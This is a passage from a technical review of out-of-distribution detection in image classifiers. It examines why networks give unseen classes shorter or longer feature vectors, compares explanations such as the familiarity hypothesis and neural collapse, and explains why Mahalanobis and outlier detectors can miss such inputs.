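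All ten classes come from the same dataset, so a difference in how people collected or processed the photographs cannot explain the gap. But the result may not distinguish being close to the origin from being close to the average of the features. VGG32 uses a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers to a fifth of their size instead of setting them to zero, so its features can be negative and their average could lie near the origin.

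The gap doesn't depend on vectors growing without limit. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, tends to keep them short. Dietterich and Guyer reproduce a run by Vaze and colleagues with ten times their usual weight decay, and unseen classes still had much smaller feature norms. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a gap formed even when weight decay shortened all the vectors during training.

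The pattern does not seem to require class labels either. Dietterich and Guyer report that Tack and colleagues (2020) saw it in a ResNet-18 trained with contrastive learning, in which the network learns to match altered copies of the same image and tell them apart from other images.

Park and colleagues tested the role of labels directly by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in five ways:

- with the ordinary class labels;
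- with a separate label for each image, shared by its altered copies;
- with a separate label for each image and no altered copies;
- with one of two labels assigned at random;
- with the same label for every image.

They then compared CIFAR-10 with six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and the classes of CIFAR-100. They used the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the features. Training, even on random labels, made this norm separate the other datasets from CIFAR-10's training images. The only exception was the last scheme, which gave the network nothing to tell apart.

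The separation carried over to new CIFAR-10 images only when images with the same label had something in common, as they do with class labels or altered copies. It did not carry over with random labels or with a separate label for each unaltered image. Park and colleagues interpret this as the difference between memorising and generalising. A network may give long vectors only to images it has memorised, so the relevant comparison for a detector is between unseen classes and new images of known classes.

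Park and colleagues also counted nonzero features, and found fewer for images of known classes than for images from other datasets. Together with Dietterich and Guyer's count, this suggests that images of known classes activate a few features strongly, while images of unseen classes activate more features weakly. The average of many known classes also has many weakly active features, because each class contributes its own features at reduced strength. Unseen classes may therefore lie close to both the origin and the average in these networks, although neither count measures distance to the average.

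### A point found with noise

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure distance from a different point. They report that inputs unlike the training data concentrate around a point F*, which they call the feature space singularity, and they use the distance from it as a score:

FSSD(z) = ‖z − F*‖.

Huang and colleagues find F* by giving the network images of pure noise, in which every pixel has a random value, and averaging the resulting vectors. The score would be the feature norm if F* were at the origin, but the method doesn't require F* to be there. According to Huang and colleagues, F* is close to where the network places all inputs before training, when its weights are still random. Training then moves the known classes away from F* and moves dissimilar inputs much less.

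One demonstration used LeNet, a small network, trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. Before training, the digits and the clothing occupied the same small region. After training, the digits had moved away, while the clothing remained near F*. In a network trained on photographs of celebrities, images without faces were closest to F*, followed by low-quality faces and then high-quality faces, so the distance reflects image quality as well as novelty.

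Huang and colleagues' detection results are harder to use as evidence about the penultimate layer. Like the original Mahalanobis method, their full method alters each image before scoring it and combines distances from many layers. It sets the weights for those distances using a validation set that includes examples of the inputs it has to detect. Several of their tests use blurred faces or corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs instead of new classes.

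### Measurements on ImageNet

Evidence from ImageNet classifiers is much less consistent. Liu and Qin used the L1 norm alone as a score on a ResNet-50 with 76.65% accuracy. The AUROC was 0.909 on iNaturalist (photographs of species), 0.882 on textures and 0.785 on OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

The effect was weaker when the unseen classes resembled the training classes. AUROC was 0.688 on SSB-hard, a set of 1,000 classes that Vaze and colleagues chose for their similarity to ImageNet's, and 0.683 on NINCO, a collection of unseen classes with any images of ImageNet classes removed. This means that if we randomly pair an image from a seen class with one from an unseen class, the unseen image has the larger norm almost a third of the time.

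Müller and Hein tested a range of publicly available ImageNet models and found that NINCO images tended to have larger feature norms than ImageNet images, whether or not the model had first trained on another large dataset. They conclude that the pattern reported by Park and colleagues "does not hold generally", and point out that the earlier observations came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

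Both groups compared ImageNet with NINCO, so the choice of datasets cannot explain why they disagree. However, Liu and Qin summed the features (the L1 norm), whereas Müller and Hein used Euclidean length. The vectors (4, 0) and (2, 2) have the same L1 norm, but their Euclidean lengths are 4 and 2.83. If unseen images activate many features weakly, as they seem to in the CIFAR-10 networks, switching to Euclidean length should make their feature vectors look shorter. Müller and Hein observed the opposite, so differences between the networks more likely explain the disagreement.

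Architecture may not be the main difference between those networks. The energy score had an FPR95 of 94.7% for NINCO images on a ResNet-50 from Müller and Hein's collection (80.9% accuracy), compared with 60.6% on Liu and Qin's ResNet-50. The two networks represented the same unseen classes very differently despite having the same architecture. This is only indirect evidence about feature norms, because energy depends on direction as well as length.

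Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, also differ from one another. Müller and Hein found that a large fraction of NINCO images had comparatively small feature norms in SwinV2-B, even though NINCO images had larger norms in many other models. Liu and Qin's results on another Swin v2 network indirectly support this finding. Adding the L1 norm to a score based mainly on angles raised AUROC on all five unseen datasets, including from 0.767 to 0.790 on NINCO, as one would expect if unseen classes tend to have smaller norms. On ViT-B/16, a different transformer, the same addition raised AUROC on SSB-hard from 0.872 to 0.889 but lowered it slightly on NINCO and iNaturalist.

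### Plain images and noise

Images of noise or a single colour had fairly small feature norms in most of Müller and Hein's models, unlike natural images from unseen classes. They suggest that an image with little variation in colour activates the network weakly.

This raises a difficulty for Huang and colleagues' use of noise to locate F*. If noise gives short vectors, F* must lie near the origin, and the distance from F* is roughly the feature norm. Natural images with longer vectors than the known classes would then be farther from F*, so the score would rank them as more familiar. In such a network, noise and very dissimilar inputs may therefore concentrate near F*, as Huang and colleagues observed, but new classes of ordinary objects may not.

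Visual simplicity may also explain some of the evidence from small networks. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), Yu, Shin and colleagues used the norm of a hidden layer in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to detect unseen images. AUROC was 0.987 for house numbers but 0.846 for photographs of places. They argue that house numbers are easier to detect because they are visually simpler than CIFAR-10 images, while the photographs of places are about as complex. Vaze and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection because its known and unseen images come from the same dataset.

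### Results from different layers

Yu and colleagues got these results from the second-to-last block of the ResNet-18, where a block is a small group of layers. Images from other datasets produced small norms in that block and were much easier to separate from known images than in the last block. Their norms in the last block were large and overlapped heavily with those of known images.

This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, who studied the same architecture and training dataset. However, Yu and colleagues measured the norm of the feature map, which holds the value of every feature at every position in the image. The network later averages each feature over the positions to get z. Suppose a feature has 16 positions. A value of 1 at every position gives its map a norm of 4, while a value of 16 at one position and 0 elsewhere gives a norm of 16. In both cases, the feature's value in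 z is the average, 1. Unseen images could therefore have feature maps with a large norm but a small feature norm if they activate features strongly in only a few places.

The best layer also varies with architecture. Yu and colleagues cut training images into nine pieces and rearranged the pieces to create stand-ins for unseen classes. In their ImageNet networks, the ratio between the norms of the original and scrambled images was largest in the last block of VGG16 and MobileNetV3, but one block earlier in ResNet-50.

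In Liu and Qin's tests of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding the L1 norm to their angle-based score left the average AUROC at 0.905. They conclude that the norm fails to capture how close unseen inputs are to the origin in this network. But their plot of such a network shows smaller L1 norms for images of house numbers than for known images. Adding the norm may not have helped simply because the angles already captured the same information.

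### Differences among known classes

The comparison is simplest if all known images have vectors of similar length, as they would if each class really formed a Gaussian cloud in a space with many dimensions. For example, if a cloud has 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean lies 32 units from the origin, the lengths of its vectors average about 45, with a standard deviation of less than 1.

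Müller and Hein drew simulated vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B and compared their lengths with those of the real training vectors. The simulated lengths varied little within each class, while the real ones varied far more, both within and between classes. An unseen class could therefore have shorter vectors than the average known class but longer vectors than many individual known classes.

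They also compared four vision transformers with the same architecture. Feature norms varied widely in three of them and very little in the fourth, which was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of altered training images and penalties that discourage overfitting. One of the three models with widely varying norms started from the same pretrained weights as the augreg model and differed only in the final stage of training. It classified ImageNet slightly more accurately than the augreg model.

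Some training methods produce short vectors for unseen classes by design. *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, 2023) scales every vector to length 1 while training a ResNet and removes the scaling at test time. Unfamiliar images then give shorter vectors than familiar ones. Without the scaling during training, length indicated the network's uncertainty much less reliably. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, 2024) also scales vectors only during training, and reports that this makes the vectors of all images much shorter.

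The table compares the vectors of unseen inputs with those of known images, using the feature norm unless it names another measure.

| Architecture | Training | Unseen inputs | Result for unseen inputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG32 | Six CIFAR-10 classes | Other four CIFAR-10 classes (near) | Shorter on average | Vaze and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | Contrastive, without class labels | Unseen classes | Shorter | Tack and colleagues, as reported by Dietterich and Guyer |
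| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 with class labels, or with labels shared by altered copies | Six other datasets (near and far) | Smaller L1 norm | Park and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 with random labels, or one label per unaltered image | Six other datasets (near and far) | Smaller L1 norm than training images, but the gap does not carry over to new known images | Park and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 with class labels | Other datasets (mostly far) | Large feature-map norms in the last block, small ones in the block before | Yu and colleagues |
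| LeNet | Handwritten digits | Clothing (far) | Closer to F* | Huang and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | SSB-hard and NINCO (near) | Smaller L1 norm in 68–69% of pairs | Liu and Qin |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O (far) | Smaller L1 norm in 78–91% of pairs | Liu and Qin |
| SwinV2-B | Larger dataset, then ImageNet | NINCO (near) | A large fraction comparatively short | Müller and Hein |
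| Range of public models | ImageNet, with and without pretraining | NINCO (near) | Often longer | Müller and Hein |
| Range of public models | ImageNet, with and without pretraining | Noise and plain colours (far) | Shorter in most models | Müller and Hein |
| ResNet | Vectors scaled to length 1 during training | Unfamiliar images | Shorter | Haas |

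## Why would a network map unseen classes to short vectors?

Training uses only known classes, so if a network gives shorter vectors to unseen classes, as many small networks do, this must be a side effect of learning to classify the known ones. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Each starts with something training does to known images, then needs a further step to explain why images from unseen classes would get shorter vectors. That step is usually the weakest part of the argument, and it can fail. Müller and Hein found many ImageNet models that give longer vectors to unseen classes.

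### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer set out to explain why the maximum logit is a good novelty score. Their familiarity hypothesis holds that it works mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing from an image, rather than that novel ones are present. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training produces features that respond to patterns found in the known classes.
2. Most of these features are positive when their pattern is present and zero when it is absent.
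3. The logit of a class gives positive weights to the patterns typical of that class.
4. An object from an unseen class contains fewer of those patterns.
5. Its largest logit is therefore smaller.

This conclusion about logits extends to the length of the vector only if no other features become more active in place of the missing ones. In the CIFAR-10 counts given earlier, about 10 features were strongly active for known classes and 6 for unseen ones. If each of those features had a value of 2 and all the others were zero, the vectors would have lengths of 6.3 and 4.9.

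*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) describes why learned features might not respond to unseen classes. A convolutional network passes small filters over the output of the previous layer, and a filter responds most strongly where the pattern beneath it matches its weights. Training shapes the filters to match patterns that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image rarely matches them well, and when it does match some, it often matches a combination that no known class produces. Its vector should then be short, point in an unusual direction, or both. In ResNet-18 networks trained on several datasets, images from other datasets tended to have shorter vectors that were less closely aligned with any class's weights.

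*DAVIS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for individual features. For most of them, the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the activation were higher on known images than on out-of-distribution ones. This can be true even though, as described above, known images have fewer nonzero features. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 on one known class in ten, 0 on the other known classes, and 0.5 on every unseen image. It is active on only a tenth of known images and on all unseen ones, but its average is 1 on known images and 0.5 on unseen ones.

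### Blurring the object

Counting active features is not enough to tell whether the missing ones describe the object or its background. Dietterich and Guyer investigated this with PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with an outline of each object. They kept images with a single object and added about 295,000 images from matching ImageNet classes for training. They treated eight classes, including aeroplanes, birds and dogs, as known and seven, including buses, cats and sofas, as unseen.

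For each known image, they made a copy with the object heavily blurred and the background untouched. If zᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in image i, and z̃ᵢⱼ is its value in the blurred copy, the effect of blurring is

BE(i, j) = zᵢⱼ − z̃ᵢⱼ.

A feature is a presence feature for a class if blurring the object lowers the feature's activation by more than 0.02 on average across the class's images, and an absence feature if blurring raises it by more than 0.02. Combining this distinction with the sign of the feature's weight in the class's logit gives four types.

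| | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Less active when the object is blurred | Positive presence: logit falls | Negative presence: logit rises |
| More active when the object is blurred | Positive absence: logit rises | Negative absence: logit falls |

If unseen objects act like blurred ones, the positive presence and negative absence features should account for most of the drop in the logit. Dietterich and Guyer compared each feature's contribution to the logit (its weight times its value) with its average contribution for known images of the predicted class. In the unseen image with the smallest maximum logit, positive presence features lowered the logit by 6.23 and negative absence features by 1.11. The other two types lowered it by 0.13 and 0.05.

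Positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score across the 857 unseen images. The unseen images with the lowest scores activated these features more strongly than the average known image did, and the detector tended to miss those images.

This is good evidence that low logits come from missing object features and not from an unusual background. It is weaker evidence about vector length, because a feature with almost no weight in the logit can still lengthen the vector, and an absence feature lengthens it when the familiar object is missing. The blurring also left the object's outline intact, so features that respond only to the outline may not have been classified. The detector was also mediocre on these images, with an AUROC of 0.671.

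### Three predictions of the familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. The first was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because each class's logit relies on the features relevant to that class. It did on all five of their benchmarks, scoring 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10 and 0.732 against 0.515 on the harder of two sets of unseen ImageNet classes. But the ranking depends on the network and the test images. When Park and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against five other datasets, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.922 and the maximum logit 0.868.

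The second prediction was that hiding a familiar object would make an image look novel. When Dietterich and Guyer replaced the known PASCAL images with their blurred copies, AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, so the detector could barely tell the blurred known objects from unseen ones. Conversely, they expect a familiar object next to a novel one to keep the logit high, causing the detector to miss the novel object.

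The third was that training on additional classes would produce more informative features and so improve detection. They chose 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and 10 as unseen, then compared a network trained on the 10 known classes with one trained on those and the remaining 80. AUROC, computed from only the logits of the 10 known classes in both cases, rose from 0.757 to 0.886. Unseen classes still activated fewer features in the second network. The result fits the hypothesis, but another explanation, described below, also predicts that more training classes will help.

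### When unseen classes produce strong activations

Some features can respond more than usual to an unseen class. *ReAct* (2021), which introduced the method of capping features, found abnormally high activations when an ImageNet network processed iNaturalist photographs. It suggests batch normalisation as a plausible cause. Batch normalisation subtracts the training mean from each value and divides the result by the training standard deviation. Suppose a value had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 in training. If its typical value for an unseen class is 9, normalisation turns that into 4, well above the usual range. Batch normalisation is probably not the only cause, because capping also improved detection in networks that used other kinds of normalisation.

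An unseen class can also get a long vector from many weak activations. In Park and colleagues' tests of an ImageNet ResNet-50, the L1 norm alone gave an AUROC of only 0.580, but dividing it by the number of nonzero features raised this to 0.923. Unseen images had almost as much total activation as known ones, but it was spread over more features. This is consistent with the familiarity hypothesis, since the features that matter for any one known class may still be weak. The hypothesis then explains why the logits are small, without implying that the vector is short.

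### Length as a sign of confidence

Vaze and colleagues start from the cross-entropy loss, the error measure that most classifiers minimise. For an image of class c, it is

L = −w_c · z + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z).

In the earlier two-feature example, the weights are (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2. An image of class 1 has a loss of 0.31 if its vector is (1, 0) and 0.02 if its vector is (4, 0). For an image of class 2 with the same vectors, the losses are 1.31 and 4.02. A longer vector reduces the loss when the classifier is right and increases it when the classifier is wrong. Training should therefore lengthen the vectors of easy images and keep those of hard ones short. Vaze and colleagues suggest that images of unseen classes are like hard images to the network, so they get short vectors too.

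But a vector doesn't have to be short to express uncertainty. In the example, (4, 4) gives each class a probability of 50%, just as the origin does. Vaze and colleagues' smallest network had six classes and only two features, so it could only lower all the competing logits by shortening the vector. A network with 128 features has other ways to lower them, although the researchers observed the same pattern there. The comparison with hard images is also only an analogy, because training never reduced the loss on an unseen class.

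Park and colleagues connect length to confidence more directly. They simplify the classifier by replacing each weight in the final layer with +1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise. If the active features of a known image are exactly those with a weight of +1 for its class, the simplified logit for that class is the sum of the features, which equals the L1 norm when no feature is negative. They extend the argument to earlier layers. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the difference between the norm and the largest simplified logit shrank during training.

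If the L1 norm measures confidence, and confidence is lower for unseen classes, their vectors should have smaller norms. But an unseen image's active features may not match the weights of any class, so the norm can be large even when the logits are small. Suppose two features both equal 3, and two classes have simplified weights of (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Both simplified logits are zero, yet the L1 norm is 6. The ImageNet result above, with total activation spread over many features, looks like an example of this.

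### Neural collapse

Liu and Qin base their explanation on the arrangement that known classes approach when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. Let μ_c be the average vector of class c, μ_G the average of all training vectors, and C the number of classes. Neural collapse consists of four related trends:

1. **The spread within each class disappears.** The covariance of the training vectors around their own class means approaches zero.
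2. **The class means spread out evenly.** They become equally far from μ_G, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them, measured from μ_G, approaches −1/(C − 1). The angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
3. **The final layer's weights line up with the class means.** The direction of w_c approaches the direction of μ_c − μ_G.
4. **The classifier picks the nearest class mean.** Its decisions approach those of a rule that compares distances to the means.

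The first and third trends determine where the training vectors go. Since the spread within each class vanishes, every training vector z of class c approaches μ_c, and so

z − μ_G → μ_c − μ_G.

Since μ_c − μ_G comes to point in the same direction as w_c, it equals w_c multiplied by a positive number. This gives Liu and Qin's theorem:

z − μ_G → λw_c, where λ = ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ / ‖w_c‖.

In words, once the overall average has been subtracted, each training vector points along the weights of its class.

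The theorem's four trends concern only training vectors, their means and the final layer, so a network could satisfy them perfectly and still place every image of an unseen class twice as far from the origin as any image of a known class. To extend the argument to unseen classes, Liu and Qin hypothesize that these classes are unlikely to align with the weights or spread outwards, because training does not push them to do either.

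They tested the alignment hypothesis by tracking a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10. After they subtracted the average, the vectors for images of known classes pointed more closely along the weights of their predicted class than those for images of house numbers did, and this difference appeared well before training ended. They relied on norm measurements like those in the previous section to test the length hypothesis, and these measurements vary with the network.

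Experiments by Pearce and colleagues suggest that a regular arrangement of the known classes helps detection but isn't sufficient. They fixed the final-layer weights of a small network in various arrangements and trained the rest of it on three classes of handwritten digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly, but among the fixed arrangements, only the evenly spaced one gave a high AUROC for distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing. They also compared two networks that had both developed well-spaced classes. The one trained on digits assigned low confidence to clothing, while the one trained on a simple low-dimensional task assigned high confidence to inputs far from its training data.

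### Signals that fade layer by layer

The explanation by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, involves every layer of the network. They observed that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction that the network could make without looking at the input,

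f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ),

where L is the loss and yᵢ is the label of training example i. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, f* assigns each class its share of the training labels. With ten equally common classes, that means 10% each.

They attribute this to the directions that each layer amplifies. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias, a list of constants that are the same for every image. After training, the matrix strongly amplifies only a few directions, and the representations of training images lie mostly along them. If an unfamiliar input has less of its representation in those directions, the layer passes on a weaker signal. This weakening compounds across layers. If each of ten layers preserved 80% as much of an unfamiliar input's signal as of a familiar one's, the unfamiliar input would finish with about 11% as much signal. The biases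 do not shrink, so they increasingly determine the output.

Kang and colleagues checked each part of this explanation on rotated digits and on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. As the rotation or noise increased, less of the representation lay along the main directions of the next weight matrix, and the signal in later layers became weaker. When they set the representation in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to f*. They also tested networks that predict both a value and its standard deviation. The predicted standard deviation rose as inputs became less familiar, as it should if outputs move toward f*. It would have fallen if all outputs were shrinking.

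Their theory covers a simplified ReLU network with two classes and no biases, though one result allows biases in the final layer. Training such a network with extremely small steps favours weight matrices that each amplify little more than one direction. If the representations of unfamiliar inputs have almost no component in that direction at even one layer, the final output must be small. Kang and colleagues present it as a hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs usually lack this component, because training does not control the direction of their representations.

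Most of their tests use familiar classes in unfamiliar forms, such as a rotated 6, so the correct labels stay the same. Their closest test to unseen classes uses two datasets called BREEDS, where the test images belong to the same broad classes as the training images but to different subclasses. The mechanism doesn't depend on the labels, so it could also apply to unseen classes. They also found weaker signals when an ImageNet network processed sketches and artistic renditions. But sketches often have little colour variation, and Müller and Hein found that plain images tend to give short vectors whatever their class, so part of this effect may have little to do with unfamiliarity.

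Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Images that they altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger signals than ordinary digits at every layer, perhaps because the alterations aligned the representations more closely with the weights. Random bright and dark pixels also strengthened the signal in a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, and led to higher age estimates, although blurring the faces weakened the signal. The researchers suspect that the network used uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong signal if it contains features that the network responds to.

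The evidence is mixed on whether the effect grows with depth. Park and colleagues found that norm-based detection improved in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18, but Yu and colleagues got better results from the second-to-last block than from the last. They note that unfamiliar images can activate a network's filters and that cross-entropy training pushes the final feature vector to be large.

### Rate of change instead of length

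*Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm of Representation* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation based on how quickly the representation z changes with the image. It studies the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much a slight change in each pixel changes each feature. The Jacobian's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures the overall sensitivity of z to the image.

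They consider training that pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. If every image of a class ends up at nearly the same point, small changes within the class barely move z, so the Jacobian norm there approaches zero. Now suppose that one image gradually turns into an image of another class. The representation has to travel from one class to the other, and the length of its path is the rate of change added up along the way:

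path length = ∫₀¹ ‖dz/dt‖ dt.

Pushing the classes further apart lengthens this path. Almost none of the movement happens inside the known classes, so most of it must happen on images that belong to neither class. The total Jacobian norm over images outside the known classes therefore increases.

The proof assumes that pushing classes apart never reduces the rate of change along any smooth path between them and always lengthens the part of a straight path that lies outside the known classes. These assumptions contain much of the conclusion. The theorem also concerns the total Jacobian norm over all possible images outside the known classes, most of which don't show anything recognizable. A specific unseen class could have a low Jacobian norm without affecting that total much.

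The experiments support the general trend. Before training, the Jacobian norm did not separate known from unseen classes. Training raised it for both, but it ended up higher for unseen ones. It was also higher for blends of two images from known classes than for the images themselves. The gap between known and unseen classes grew with the number of known classes, so if this account is right, training on more classes should make unseen ones easier to detect.

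None of this implies that unseen classes have short vectors. In the two-feature example, a straight path from (4, 0) to (0, 4) passes through (2, 2), which has length 2.83, but every vector on a circular arc between the same endpoints has length 4. In the main model that Park and colleagues tested for the Jacobian account, every vector had length 1 by design, yet the model still separated known from unseen classes. They also say that known and unseen classes can be separate even if their Jacobian norms are equal, and describe the Jacobian as one factor among many.

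### Why confidence can also grow without limit

A theorem seems to conflict with the idea that unfamiliar inputs give weak signals. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input x by a large enough number α makes a ReLU network almost certain of its answer. For every ε > 0, there is an α and a class k such that

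exp(ℓₖ(αx)) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ(αx)) ≥ 1 − ε.

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus constants in each. As α grows, αx eventually enters one region and stays there, so every logit then changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, which is very unlikely in a trained network, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. For example, if two classes start with equal logits and the gap grows by 0.5 each time α increases by 1, the probability of the class with the larger logit is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. The final layer is linear, so the logits can grow without limit only if z does too. Inputs infinitely far from the training data therefore have infinitely long vectors, which is the opposite of what the other explanations predict.

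The two results describe different kinds of distance. Pearce and colleagues use "far" to mean unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values, whereas the theorem concerns inputs αx as α grows without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so αx eventually stops being a valid image. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel by α also multiplies z by α. If an unfamiliar image gives a vector a quarter as long as a typical known one, making its pixel values four times as large cancels the difference. A large input can therefore produce a long vector even if only a small part of it matches what the network amplifies.

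In Hein and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on new CIFAR-10 images, but 80.0% on house numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100. However, scaling up random noise raised the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor needed was 8.1 for this network, and between 1.5 and 28.1 for networks trained on other datasets.

The limit on pixel values does not completely remove the problem. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise to the valid range, their ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images. The unfamiliar images that researchers usually test therefore tend to produce weak responses, but not every image outside the known classes does. In those usual tests, Pearce and colleagues found that high confidence far from the training data caused fewer failures than unseen images whose representations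 overlapped with those of known classes.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, though they make different predictions. For example, the familiarity hypothesis describes which content is missing from an image, and fading signals could be what happens inside the network as a result.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
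|---|---|---|
| Familiarity hypothesis | Unseen classes that share more parts with known classes get larger logits | Logits that do not depend on shared parts |
| Length as confidence | Unseen images have vectors about as long as those of equally uncertain known images | A large difference in length at equal confidence |
| Neural collapse | Among equally accurate networks, those closer to collapse separate unseen classes more by length | A gap unrelated to the degree of collapse |
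| Fading signals | The less an image overlaps with the directions that the layers amplify, the shorter its vector | Long vectors despite little overlap |
| Jacobian account | Small pixel changes move the vectors of unseen images more, whatever their length | Equal or lower sensitivity for unseen images |

The ImageNet models that Müller and Hein collected would be good for testing these predictions, because the same unseen classes give short vectors in some models and long vectors in others. The two vision transformers described earlier would be especially useful, because they share pretrained weights but differ in how much vector length varies. Measuring collapse, overlap and sensitivity in both would show which of the three also differ between them.

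One result described earlier favours the familiarity hypothesis over the simplest reading of neural collapse. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the vectors of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats. Training did not reward the network for aligning dogs with the weights for cats, so Liu and Qin's hypothesis suggests that the vectors of dogs would stay near the middle. The familiarity hypothesis predicts the overlap, because dogs share many of the parts that distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks.

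## How does vector length help or mislead a detector?

General-purpose outlier detectors flag examples on the outside of the data, far from the ordinary ones. Some networks give unseen classes short vectors, which lie between the known classes and the origin, so these detectors can rate them as ordinary. A score such as the feature norm instead uses the short length as evidence that an example is novel. Some methods therefore divide every vector by its length before fitting a detector, while others add the length to the score.

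### Detectors that look outwards

Garrepalli tested two general-purpose outlier detectors on the representation of a ResNet-34 trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, with the other four unseen. Averaged over five choices of known classes, AUROC was 0.443 for the local outlier factor and 0.593 for the isolation forest, compared with 0.776 for the maximum logit. The local outlier factor's AUROC was below 0.5 because it tended slightly to score unseen images as more ordinary than known ones.

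Garrepalli does not make clear which images the two outlier detectors were fitted to. In one place, Garrepalli writes of training them on the validation images, half of which came from unseen classes because the oracle detectors needed them. If so, a test image from an unseen class would have had many neighbours from its own class in the fitted data, and the local outlier factor could hardly have done better than guessing. Elsewhere, Garrepalli mentions only class-by-class forests and the combined data from all classes, without saying whether those classes include the unseen ones.

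The isolation forests were probably not grown on unseen classes. The detector took the lowest score from any class's forest, so a forest grown on an unseen class would have given that class's images low scores, making them look familiar. But class-by-class forests reached an AUROC of 0.99 on handwritten digits, using the representation of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The isolation forest's 0.593 is therefore reasonable evidence that the detector is weak, while the local outlier factor's 0.443 may only reflect the data it was fitted to.

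Detectors fitted only to known classes can also fail badly. Müller and Hein applied the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart. The detector's FPR95 averaged 95.5% over five unseen datasets, so it accepted unseen images about as often as known ones.

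Having many features makes these failures more likely. An isolation forest picks the feature for each split at random. Suppose 10 of 512 features are strongly active for a known class, and an unseen image activates them only weakly. If the image passes through eight splits in a tree, there is an 85% chance that none uses any of those 10 features.

A nearest-neighbour detector on raw vectors has a different problem, which is that it can fail to flag a vector of zeros. The class described earlier has 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 32 units from the origin. Two images of this class typically lie about 45 units apart, and the origin is also about 45 units from a typical image, so the distance to the origin would not look unusual.

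The Mahalanobis distance would also miss an image at the origin. The squared distance from the origin to the class mean is 1,024, which is also the average for the class's own images, and the threshold that accepts 95% of them is about 1,100. In the earlier two-feature example, the origin was easy to detect because the clouds were densest in the middle. With 1,024 features, almost every image lies about 32 units from its class mean, and the origin is no farther away.

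Garrepalli got the best results from both outlier detectors on a network trained with triplet loss, which places images of the same class closer to each other than to images of other classes. The local outlier factor reached an AUROC of 0.660 and the isolation forest reached 0.679. One layer earlier in the same kind of network, they reached 0.462 and 0.428. Garrepalli suggests that the detectors did well because they rely on distances, which triplet loss trains directly. But triplet training also gave the final vectors a length of 1, which may have helped.

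### Why the Mahalanobis distance accepts short vectors

The Mahalanobis method's assumption of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix S limits how much the vectors can vary in length. If a class has mean μ, the average squared length of its vectors is

E‖z‖² = tr(S) + ‖μ‖²,

where tr(S) is the sum of the variances of the features. Müller and Hein use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often the squared length differs from this average by at least ε:

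P(|‖z‖² − tr(S) − ‖μ‖²| ≥ ε) ≤ Var(‖z‖²) / ε².

With many features, high values in some tend to offset low values in others, so the squared length varies little relative to its average. In the 1,024-feature class, the squared length has an average of 2,048 and a variance of 6,144. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 96% of the vectors have squared lengths within ε = 400 of that average, and therefore lengths between 40.6 and 49.5.

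Vector lengths in SwinV2-B vary much more than this Gaussian model allows. To look for the cause, Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from each training vector and compared the results with a Gaussian along three directions. Extreme values were far more common than in a Gaussian, a pattern known as heavy tails. They found the same pattern in other models on which the Mahalanobis distance works badly.

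They also tested whether the classes share a covariance matrix. If S_c is the covariance of class c alone, the relative difference between its variance and the shared variance in direction u is uᵀAu, where

A = S^(−1/2) (S_c − S) S^(−1/2).

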